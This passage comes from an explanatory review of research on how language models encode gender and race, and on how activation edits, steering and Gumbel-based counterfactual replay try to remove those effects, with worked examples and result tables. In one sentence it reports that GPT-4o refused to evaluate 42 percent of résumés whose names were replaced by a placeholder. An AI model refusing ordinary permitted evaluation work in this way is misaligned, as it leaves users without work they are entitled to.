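To decide which layers to edit, the researchers added noise to the occupation word, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the stereotyped pronoun. Layers in the upper middle of the network did, and they seemed to carry less information about definitions. In those layers, DAMA finds the directions most closely related to pronoun choice and changes the weights so the layers no longer output anything along those directions. The edited model is the same size as before and needs no intervention while it runs.

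In the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, the edit removed the effect of the stereotype but also most of the effect of stated gender. It reduced a from 0.235 to −0.005 and b from 0.072 to −0.006, so for "lifeguard" the fitted gap between "he" and "she" went from 21 percentage points in favour of "he" to 1 point in favour of "she". It also reduced c from 0.320 to 0.038. For a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype rating, the gap shrank from 39 points to 3.

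The edit also raised perplexity from 26.1 to 28.9, although scores on question-answering tests hardly changed. Before the edit, the model was 40.3 percentage points more accurate on WinoBias at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the answer fitted a stereotype than when it went against one. The edit almost perfectly balanced the model's pronouns on one type of prompt, but it only reduced this gap to 31.5 points.

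In *Dual Debiasing* (2025), Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil tried to preserve stated gender. Their new version, 2DAMA, also uses words such as "king" and "queen" to identify directions that carry too much of those words' gender, and leaves those directions unchanged. The table shows results for both methods on Llama 3, along with the earlier results.

| Model | Influence of stereotypes (a) | Influence of definitions (c) |
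|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | 0.320 |
| with DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 | 0.316 |
| with DAMA | 0.185 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| with DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| with 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

On Llama 3, DAMA left about a quarter of the influence of definitions and about a quarter of the influence of stereotypes. 2DAMA left 63 percent and 53 percent, respectively, so it was only slightly more selective. Much of the improvement in c comes from removing less of both.

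The two may be hard to separate because models use many of the same neurons and connections for both, as *GKnow* finds in Llama 3.1 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Switching off the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 most responsible for stereotyped answers cut the average probability of those answers from 68 to 47 percent. It also cut the probability of the correct answer from 91 to 80 percent on prompts that state a gender. The model preferred the correct answer on all of those prompts before the edit, but got about 10 percent of them wrong afterwards. Testing only stereotyped prompts would not have revealed these errors.

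Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used a version of Zur's alignment search on newer models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In their prompts, a technician who uses "they" has a bad day and a customer who uses "she" feels energetic. The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician, which could be the stated one ("they"), the most recent one ("she") or the stereotypical one ("he"). The researchers found coordinates for all three. For stereotypes, the best interchange intervention accuracy ranged from 60 percent in a small OLMo model to 90 percent in Gemma 2.

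The coordinates for stereotypes overlapped with those for the stated pronoun, probably because both link a pronoun to an occupation. Trinley and colleagues didn't try removing either set, but the overlap suggests that deleting the stereotype coordinates could also remove a model's information about which pronoun a particular technician uses.

### Whom the pronoun refers to

Even an accurate measure of pronoun odds can mislead, because the pronoun may not refer to the worker. In "The doctor said that she will recover quickly", "she" is probably the patient. Zur checked this by hand for 30 prompts and reported an "underlying bias" rate of 0.47 for the original GPT-2, 0.60 for ROME, and 0.90 or 0.93 for the fixed interventions.

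It is unclear whether a high rate suggests that the removal worked or that it failed. The thesis defines the rate as the share of outputs in which the pronoun refers to the worker. By that definition, the fixed interventions made the pronouns more informative, since they referred to the worker in 27 or 28 of 30 outputs instead of 14. But Zur treats the 0.90 as evidence that deeper bias remains, which would make sense if it were the share of pronouns that refer to someone else. In that case, most of the balanced pronouns would not show which gender GPT-2 associates with doctors and nurses.

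A model can also avoid an anti-stereotypical pronoun by adding a character. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a model continuing a wedding scene that begins with "the nurse and his partner". The model usually made the nurse a man, as the pronoun implies, but in some stories it introduced a man called Marcus who was marrying a nurse called Sarah. "His" then referred to Marcus, and the nurse was a woman.

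### What comes after the pronoun

Even when the pronoun refers to the worker, the rest of the sentence can be stereotyped. In an example from Zur, GPT-2 edited with ROME continued "The doctor was promoted because" with "she had a baby". This counts as progress on the pronoun test, since "she" is the anti-stereotypical pronoun for a doctor, but the sentence attributes a woman's promotion to motherhood instead of her work.

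Pronoun odds cover only one word, so they can't detect whether the pronoun changes the text that follows. Suppose a model chose "he" and "she" equally often for doctors, but wrote that the men were promoted for saving lives and the women for having babies. Its total effect would look ideal, even though changing the pronoun would change the reason for the promotion. Testing for this requires comparing the continuations of "The doctor was promoted because he" and "The doctor was promoted because she", which none of the pronoun measures above does.

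*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares whole stories written by a newer model, OLMo 3. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote short stories about workers in 15 occupations before and after each of three later stages of training. These stages trained it on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions.

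When the prompt didn't state a gender, each stage of training made female characters more common. By the end, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the original model, enough to raise a share of 50 percent to 76 percent. For all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of US workers. But the model still associated some jobs with women much more than others.

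The researchers also ran a swap test by stating the worker's gender in the prompt. Each training stage made the stories about men more varied in content. The first stage increased variety less for women, and after the second and third stages the stories about women were not significantly more varied than the original model's. Counting "he" and "she" would not reveal this difference, because the prompts already stated the worker's gender.

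## Removing gender's effect on hiring recommendations

A model that screens job applicants may receive a whole résumé, a job description and several pages about the employer, which is much more text than short prompts like "She feels happy" or "The nurse said that". In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether setting a model's internal encoding of gender and race to a fixed value still works on these longer inputs.

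The experiment started with 120 real résumés from IT workers and excluded nine very long ones. Each remaining résumé came in versions that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)", which signalled race (Black or White) and gender (female or male). For each version, the model recommended whether to interview the candidate. Bias was measured as the difference between two groups' interview rates on the same résumés. For example, a model that recommends interviews for 41 percent of the female versions and 33 percent of the male ones has a gap of 8 percentage points in favour of women.

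The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as four smaller models whose activations, unlike those of the first three, outsiders can edit. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### Bias that appears only in realistic contexts

In a simple version of the test without employer details, the four smaller models showed average gaps of at most 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's race gap rose from 2 points to almost 12. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent. All sizeable gaps favoured Black candidates and women.

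The gender gaps were usually smaller than the race gaps. The largest average gaps were 7.8 points, for GPT-4o and Gemini, when the prompt combined Meta's details with the selective limit and asked for written reasoning. There, GPT-4o picked 16.1 percent of the men and 23.9 percent of the women. It had favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple test, so the realistic details enlarged a gender bias that was already partly visible.

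Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stern warning against favouring any group, advice to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about fair hiring. None was reliably the best. In the selective test, GPT-4o had its smallest gender gap (3.6 points) with the long statement, while Gemini had its largest (14 points). These tests can't show how much bias the instructions removed, because no prompt lacked an instruction. They measure only the bias that remained.

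Other studies have also found that instructions have little effect. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender lowered the increase to 0.14, not a significant reduction. The two prompt-based remedies in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were also ineffective. Most models in that study rated women as more hirable but recommended paying them less.

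Karvonen and Marks also searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender in settings where the decisions were biased, and found none. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Tamika Williams because her "core IT skills are transferable" from government work to the private sector, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

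The language about diversity on Meta's careers page doesn't seem to explain the bias, which was about as large after the researchers deleted that language. Part of the explanation may be that the realistic prompts made the models more selective. Mistral accepted 87 percent of candidates in the simple test and 40 percent when the prompt included details about Meta. A slight preference for women changes the decision only for borderline candidates, and there are few of those when almost everyone gets an interview. Selectivity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini accepted about 43 percent of both men and women under one instruction.

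Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found signs of such a hidden leaning in three small models. They looked for a direction in the activations that represents expertise by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements by beginners. Moving the activations along this direction changed hiring decisions on a version of the same résumé test. In the smallest model, moving them one way raised the hiring rate from 50 to 75 percent, and moving them the other way lowered it to 25 percent. The candidates' positions along the direction differed by race and gender, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. In one of the models, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so the direction may not measure the same thing in every model.

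*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary study of mortgage decisions, reports a similar pattern for race. Gemma-3 12B treated applicants with Black and White names equally, but adding the average difference between its activations for the two groups, multiplied by 5 to 40, could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. This shows that the model can respond to an exaggerated race signal, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would respond to a natural one.

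A fair result on short prompts is therefore weak evidence of fairness on longer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 13 models for gender bias on 48,048 pairs of applicants, using job postings that gave only the firm, title, location and date. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. But Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 7.8 points in the selective test, so GPT-5.4-mini might also show a gap there.

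### Moving every input to the same point

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four smaller models. The gender node G here is the model's internal encoding of the gender that a name and pronouns signal. The edit works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on short, artificial decision scenarios about men and women, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages m and w.
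2. Subtract w from m, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u that tracks gender.
3. Find the position of each average along u, written m·u and w·u, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The midpoint of the two positions is b.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move the activations v for every word along u until their position is b.

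In symbols, the edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where b = ½(m·u + w·u)

Suppose a layer has two activations with equal standard deviations, and the averages are w = (0, 0) and m = (6, 8). The difference has length 10, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The women's average is at position 0 and the men's at 10, so b = 5. The female version of a résumé produces the activations (2, 1), and the male version produces (8, 9). Their positions are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 12. The edit moves the first forward by 3 and the second back by 7:

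(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

(8, 9) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The rest of the network now receives the same activations for both versions, so it must give both the same answer.

This is a fixed intervention on G, much like Zur's midpoint vector for BERT. Zur learned the gender coordinates by testing how swapping them changed the output, whereas Karvonen and Marks only compare averages. Their evidence that the direction matters comes from the model's decisions after the edit. They also edit every layer, so a copy of the gender signal is less likely to remain in a later one. They correct for race in the same way at the same time.

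The edit makes the two versions identical only if they differ purely along u. If the male version had produced (12, 6), its position along u would still be 12, but the edit would move it to (7.8, 0.4), and the model could still distinguish the two versions.

Dividing by the standard deviations can also leave part of the average gender difference in place. If the second activation had twice the standard deviation of the first, step 2 would turn the difference (6, 8) into (6, 4) before scaling, so u would point in a different direction from the original difference. After the edit, the two averages would still be 3.3 apart, a third of the original distance. LEACE makes the averages equal. Karvonen and Marks accept the looser edit because the division reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general abilities.

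### What remained after the edit

The table shows the gender gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour women. The General Motors prompts also included the selective limit.

| Model | Simple test | Meta | Meta, edited | General Motors | General Motors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
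| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The edit reduced every gap of more than a point. This was a demanding test because the directions came from artificial scenarios that looked nothing like the résumés. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to remove race from two smaller models, using distributed alignment search, only halved the bias and carried over poorly to other prompts.

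The averages hide how much the edit's effect varied between prompts. With Meta's details and the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's gap from 3.6 points to 5.4. With the long statement about fair hiring, it turned a 0.5-point gap in favour of women into a 3.2-point gap in favour of men. These two results partly cancel out in the average of 0.7. Each rate is based on only about 220 decisions, so some of this variation could be chance.

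Decisions that change in opposite directions also cancel out in these gaps. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Changing the name changed the decision in 5.4 percent of pairs, almost three times the gap of 1.9 points. In one test by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet's gaps were 10 to 11 points, but its decision depended on the candidate's name and pronouns for 63 résumés, more than half of the set. Karvonen and Marks report only interview rates for the edited models, so gender could still affect many more candidates than the gaps suggest.

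Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. Setting the positions to zero instead of the midpoint worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 in early trials, but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit also changed how strict some models were. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent, which would give an employer a quarter more interviews. Correcting bias can't fully explain this rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Before the edit, the model favoured Black candidates and picked 59 percent of them, so treating everyone like the favoured group would have raised the average to only 59 percent. After the edit, it picked 67 percent of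 both Black and White candidates. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judges résumés.

### Cues the edit could miss

The test changes only the name and pronouns, so, like other swap tests, it misses any effect of gender on the candidate's experience or education. A résumé can also reveal gender through details that have little to do with the job.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a cue for race other than names. They replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points. After the edit to the models' race direction, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. The race direction came from scenarios that didn't use these colleges, so it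 seems to capture more than names. Karvonen and Marks didn't run an equivalent test for gender, such as adding a women's college.

Descriptions of a candidate's character would be a harder test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The female versions used phrases such as "understanding" and "people manager", while the male versions used phrases such as "technical" and "technical lead". Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

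Keita and colleagues separated the two kinds of cue by recombining them on 300 résumés, so that some candidates had a woman's name and male-coded phrases, or the reverse. They ran four models, each as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male-coded phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, so an edit that neutralised only these would leave the rest of it.

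The case for removing the rest of gender's effect is less clear, because "technical lead", like the name of a women's college, may give information about both the candidate's qualifications and their gender.

If the name is the only cue to gender, deleting it is simpler than editing activations. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, the male and female prompts became identical, so the gender effect disappeared, apart from noise. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 percent of these résumés. Deletion also fails when other cues remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models on anonymised résumés and finds that details such as hobbies and languages can still introduce bias.

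An edit can also change a model's output while leaving plenty of gender information in its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares ways of switching the gender in Llama-2 7B's activations, rather than fixing it at a midpoint. Before any edit, newly trained classifiers could identify the gender 78 percent of the time. After three simple edits, the model was usually more likely to choose words of the new gender, but classifiers identified the original one 89 to 99 percent of the time. A more complex method reduced this to 63 percent, but accuracy at identifying the person's profession fell from 56 to 50 percent. Later layers may still use the remaining gender information on some prompts, even if they don't on others.

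### Steering away from biased answers

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan et al., 2025) uses a direction in the model's activations that tracks biased answers instead of gender. In one example, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old arranged a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. The unbiased answer is that there is not enough information, and the biased answer is the 58-year-old. Li, Fan and colleagues record the activations after each answer and average the differences over 110 such examples to get a vector that points from biased to unbiased answers. A separate classifier reads the activations as the model runs, and the method adds the vector to them only when the classifier predicts a biased answer.

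This helped on questions like those used to build it. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 71 to 90 percent. Its preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs, a different kind of test, fell only from 67.8 to 66.8 percent.

The vector may partly encode a preference for the answer "not enough information", which would improve accuracy on these questions without changing how the model uses gender or age. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* criticises FairSteer for relying on correlation, because FairSteer never tests which activations carry the effect of the protected attribute. Li and colleagues show that adding the vector changes the answers, but they don't show that the activations it changes caused the bias.

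Unlike a fixed intervention, adding a vector also can't make a counterfactual pair equal. In the two-activation example, adding the same vector to both (2, 1) and (8, 9) leaves the distance between them unchanged. If the classifier flags only one of the two résumés, only that résumé's activation changes, so the distance may shrink or grow.

### Steering a model for tables

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran) uses counterfactual pairs to find its vector. The experiments concern race rather than gender, and they use TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, instead of a language model. One dataset describes children with possible urinary tract infections, and the other describes defendants who may reoffend.

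The researchers made counterfactual records in two ways. A flip changes only the race field, while the other method uses a small language model to change any other features it predicts race would have affected. The difference between the activations for the real and counterfactual records gives a steering vector. They tested each vector on both datasets, which gives eight settings. The total effect in the table is the average change in predicted probability between a record and its counterfactual.

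| Vector learned from | Tested on | Change in total effect (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, flips | Infections | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infection data, flips | Reoffending | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending data, flips | Infections | −12.5 | −1.0 |
| Reoffending data, flips | Reoffending | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| Infection data, model-written | Infections | −2.1 | 0 |
| Infection data, model-written | Reoffending | −1.8 | −2.0 |
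| Reoffending data, model-written | Infections | −8.8 | 0 |
| Reoffending data, model-written | Reoffending | −4.6 | −0.6 |

Steering reduced the total effect in seven of the eight settings, and the vectors carried over from one dataset to the other. Vectors from flips usually removed more of the effect but also reduced accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues suggest that flips create unrealistic records, so part of the vector reflects this lack of realism rather than race. The comparison is uneven because the model-written sets were smaller and included only records that passed a check for causal consistency.

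Most of the reduction was in the direct effect, and the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings. In the researchers' formulas, the intermediate variable is the activations of one layer, not the other features in the record. The direct effect is therefore whatever bypasses that layer, which could include the influence of correlated features. For this reason, the formulas don't support the researchers' interpretation that steering removed the influence of race itself but not its influence through correlated features.

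It is also unclear why steering at this layer works. The researchers chose it because switching it off reduced the effect of race more than switching off any other layer, but the reduction was only 1.6 percent. If steering adds the same vector to the activations for a record and its counterfactual, it doesn't bring them closer together at that layer, so the smaller total effect must come from how the later computation responds. The vector may push predictions towards 0 or 1, where changes in the input have less effect. That would reduce the measured effect of race without removing race from the computation, and might also explain some of the lost accuracy.

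## Replaying the same text with the gender changed

Suppose a language model writes a short biography that calls its subject a doctor. Researchers then edit the model's encoding of gender and run it again, and the new biography is about a nurse. The edit may have caused the difference, or the model may have randomly sampled a different word. If the unedited model writes "doctor" 60 percent of the time and "nurse" 40 percent, two biographies it writes independently will differ on this word 48 percent of the time.

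Running both models many times, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared sentiment, averages out these chance differences. This measures the edit's effect on the distribution of outputs, but not how it would have changed a particular text. Suppose the edit lowers the share of doctors to 47.5 percent. Perhaps about 12 in every 100 biographies changed from "doctor" to "nurse" and the rest stayed the same. But the totals would be identical if as many as 93 had changed, with most doctors becoming nurses and every nurse becoming a doctor. A woman who has received a rejection letter written by a model may want to know how that letter would have read with the gender changed, and she can't learn that from the totals.

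### Separating the scores from the chance

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, answer the question about a particular text by writing the random choice as an equation. At each step, a language model computes a score for every word it could write next. Add a random term U to each score, and let the model write the word with the highest sum:

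next word = the word w with the highest score(w) + U(w)

The random terms are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). With this distribution, each word wins exactly as often as the model's ordinary probabilities require:

P(w) = exp(score(w)) / (the sum of exp(score) over all words)

The equation therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it turns the model into a structural causal model whose background factors are the random terms. Fixing these terms also fixes the text. Researchers can then change the model, keep the same random terms and see how the text changes. The gender node G here is the model's internal encoding of gender, and editing it changes the scores.

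In a fictional example, "doctor" has a score of 1.2 and "nurse" 0.8, which give the 60 and 40 percent probabilities above. The edit changes the scores to 0.9 and 1.0. The table shows the result for two sets of random terms.

| Random terms (doctor, nurse) | Sums before the edit | Word | Sums after the edit | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 1.3, 1.1 | doctor | 1.0, 1.3 | nurse |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 2.1, 0.9 | doctor | 1.8, 1.1 | doctor |

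Both texts originally contained "doctor", but changing the gender would have replaced it with "nurse" in only one of them. In the other, chance favoured "doctor" so strongly that the change made no difference.

### Inferring the random terms from a finished text

Usually nobody has recorded the random terms, but the text contains information about them. If the model wrote "doctor", then "doctor" must have had the highest sum. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to carry out the three steps of abduction, action and prediction:

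1. Run the original model on the text to get the score of every possible word at every position.
2. At each position, draw the sum for the word that actually appears from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log(the sum of exp(score) over all words).
3. Draw the sum for every other word from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's score, allowing only values below the winning sum.
4. Subtract the scores from the sums to get the random terms.
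5. Edit the model and write the text again, using the same random terms at the same positions.

In the example, the shift in step 2 is log(exp(1.2) + exp(0.8)), or about 1.71. If the draws are 1.3 for "doctor" and 1.1 for "nurse", subtracting the scores gives random terms of 0.1 and 0.3. Other draws are possible, so one text has a distribution of counterfactuals. Over many draws, "doctor" stays the same 79 percent of the time and changes to "nurse" the other 21 percent. "Nurse" never changes, because the edit made it more likely relative to "doctor". About 12 percent of all biographies change, which is the smallest share that fits the new probabilities.

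Reusing the random terms also makes it practical to test the stricter version of counterfactual fairness, which requires identical outputs. If a model gives the same scores for a man and a woman at every step, the same random terms will produce the same text.

### Changes in unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether common edits change only what they are meant to. They tested GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and LLaMA3-8b. The gender edit, called MiMiC, transforms the activations at one layer so that those for men's biographies have the same average and spread as those for women's. The researchers fitted it on biographies of 15,000 male and 15,000 female professors. For comparison, they also edited single facts in GPT2-XL, so that one version placed the Louvre in Rome and another placed koalas in New Zealand.

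The prompts were the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences. The original model continued each one by up to 25 tokens (words or parts of words), and the edited model then replayed the continuation. Few of these sentences have anything to do with gender, the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all of them unchanged.

Gender steering can change details unrelated to gender. Ravfogel and colleagues print five randomly chosen examples for each edited model, and gender steering changed all five for each of GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. Each of the two factual edits left four of the same five GPT2-XL texts unchanged. In one LLaMA3-8b example, gender steering changed a moth species' location from Sri Lanka to New Guinea. In a GPT2-XL example, it changed the sources of pressure on the Belfast Agreement from the Irish government and Brussels to the Irish and British governments.

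An earlier version of the paper gives figures for all 500 prompts. Texts from the gender-steered models typically matched the original for about the first 30 percent of its length, and texts from the factual edits matched for about the first 50 percent. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, gender steering scored 0.87 for LLaMA and 0.86 for GPT2-XL, and the factual edits scored 0.98 and 0.99.

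These figures probably overstate the side effects. The earlier version drew the random term for each word in the text from the ordinary Gumbel distribution, but a word that was chosen probably had an unusually high random term, especially if its score was low. When the term drawn is too low, the word's lead over the alternatives is too small, and even a small edit can change which word is chosen. The published version corrects this.

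The corrected method can still exaggerate differences later in a text, because each random term is tied to a position. If the edited model inserts one extra word, the words after it no longer line up with their original random terms. A term that originally helped to select "Sri Lanka" might now apply one word too early, when the model is choosing "in".

### Whether the edit removed only gender's effect

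If an edit moves a moth in the generated text to another country, it has changed more than the effect of gender. The usual checks for damage can miss this. Zur's edit to GPT-2 hardly changed its perplexity, and the edit by Karvonen and Marks only slightly lowered most models' scores on multiple-choice tests. Perplexity and test scores are both averages, so they can stay the same while most individual texts change. If the original model was guessing where the moth lives, a different guess won't lower its average score.

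Such side effects count against the claim that the edit removed gender's effect and changed nothing else, but they don't by themselves violate counterfactual fairness, which doesn't require accuracy.

It is unclear how large the problem is for other edits. MiMiC pushes the activations towards those for women, and Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test a fixed intervention or an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit changed just as many Wikipedia sentences, the cause would be general disruption rather than anything about how the model encodes gender. The factual edits are a weak substitute for this random edit because they target one fact, while MiMiC affects the activations for every word.

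### From marketing to childhood education

Ravfogel and colleagues also replayed texts that do concern gender. The instruction-trained version of LLaMA3-8b used male pronouns to continue the openings of 500 biographies, and the steered model then replayed these texts. In the earlier version's results, 52.2 percent of the replayed texts had only female pronouns, 23.2 percent had only male pronouns, 16.6 percent had both and 7.6 percent had neither. By this measure, the edit fully switched the gender in about half the texts.

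It also changed people's work. One professor, Kyle, taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management in the original. In the replayed text, "she" taught early childhood education and child development. Another professor's field changed from statistical genetics to educational technology. Because both versions used the same random terms, these changes are better evidence of an effect than differences between two separately sampled biographies would be.

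There are at least two possible causes, which Ravfogel and colleagues don't separate. The edit may carry information about professions, since the men and women in its training data worked in different fields. Or the edit may change only the pronoun, and the model may then choose a subject that it associates with "she". In that case, the edit exposed a stereotype that was already in the model. To distinguish these causes, one could change "he" to "she" in the original text, leave the model unedited and replay the rest with the same random terms.

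### Editing the text and keeping the chance

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can replay a text with the gender changed. It uses the same equation, but changes words in the text instead of the model's activations. It also saves the state of the random number generator while the model writes, so it doesn't have to infer the random terms. This gives a single counterfactual for each text, but works only for texts generated with the method.

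In the researchers' opening example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. With new random terms, it thanks the user for asking. With the original terms, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer. Reusing the random seed wouldn't achieve this, because the model starts writing partway through the answer, so the random terms would no longer match their original positions.

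Changing only a name can still change how a story ends. In a story by Llama 3 8B, a sea captain called Lyra finds a magical island but loses everything she loves. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and kept the same random terms. The new story begins the same way, but Maeve gets her lost love back. Both captains are women, so gender can't explain the happy ending. A test that changed Lyra to a man's name would need a comparison like this one before anyone could attribute a new ending to gender.

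Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent census records, with each person's age, sex, race, marital status, occupation, income and other details in a fixed order. They then changed the sex and replayed the rest. For most men, income stayed the same or fell after the change, and for most women it stayed the same or rose. The same pattern appeared when the researchers kept details such as occupation fixed, which isolates the direct effect of sex. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so comparing medians would have missed the effect.

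The order of the fields determines the causal graph in this test. Changing the sex can affect only what the model writes afterwards, so it can't affect age, which comes earlier. Education comes after income, so a change in education can't explain a change in income, though it might in real life.

### Other mechanisms fit the same probabilities

All these results depend on the Gumbel equation, and other mechanisms give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose a model chooses between three words, and an edit changes only the first two probabilities:

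| Word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 50% | 30% |
| nurse | 30% | 50% |
| teacher | 20% | 20% |

A simple way to choose a word is to list the words, give each a share of the range from 0 to 100, and draw one number. If the order is doctor, nurse, teacher, then "teacher" covers 80 to 100 both before and after the edit, so a text that said "teacher" always keeps it. If the order is nurse, teacher, doctor, then "teacher" covers 30 to 50 before the edit but "nurse" covers that whole range afterwards, so every "teacher" becomes "nurse", even though the order is arbitrary. Under the Gumbel equation, "teacher" stays 83 percent of the time and becomes "nurse" 17 percent of the time.

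Ravfogel and colleagues rule out the list method because it depends on an arbitrary order. They prefer mechanisms with counterfactual stability, meaning a word can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to its own. Here "teacher" could become "nurse" but not "doctor". Several mechanisms have this property, so singling out the Gumbel equation requires a stronger assumption. If each word gets its own independent random term from one shared distribution, and the word with the highest sum is chosen, then only Gumbel terms reproduce the model's probabilities when there are more than two words. This assumption comes from Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice, and Ravfogel and colleagues say they adopt it mainly because of precedent.

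*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that counterfactuals of this kind always make the observed word more likely. In the example with two words, the edited model writes "doctor" 47.5 percent of the time, but 79 percent of the time when it replays a text that contained "doctor". This helps preserve unrelated details, but it can also preserve words that no longer fit. One replayed biography reads "she received his B.S." in chemistry. The replay may have favoured the original "his", or the edit may have only partially switched the gender.

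The choice of mechanism is less arbitrary for a language model than for a person, because a developer can decide how chance enters the model's choice of words. Chatzi and colleagues build the Gumbel equation into their text-generation software, so their counterfactuals correctly describe that software. Researchers who infer random terms for text from another sampler assume a mechanism that the sampler may not have used.

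### Turning an edited vector back into text

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), a later version of *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language*, produces counterfactual texts without replaying any random choices. A small model summarises a whole biography as one vector, and G is the encoding of gender in that vector. The method edits the vector, then uses a second model to find a text whose vector matches the edited one. The second model generates a text, computes its vector, compares that with the edited vector and revises the text, up to 20 times.

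They tried three edits: LEACE, which removes gender; MiMiC, which switches it; and MiMiC+, which switches it and then pushes the vector further in the same direction. Human raters judged the gender of the person in 100 texts for each edit and direction. After MiMiC, the raters read 86 percent of the men's biographies as about women, up from 10 percent, and 82 percent of the women's as about men, up from 3 percent.

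After LEACE was applied, raters judged the subject to be a man in 66 percent of the texts that came from women's biographies and in 64 percent of those that came from men's. The apparent gender was therefore almost unrelated to the original one, as counterfactual fairness requires. Most individual texts were still gendered, because the second model tended to choose a pronoun.

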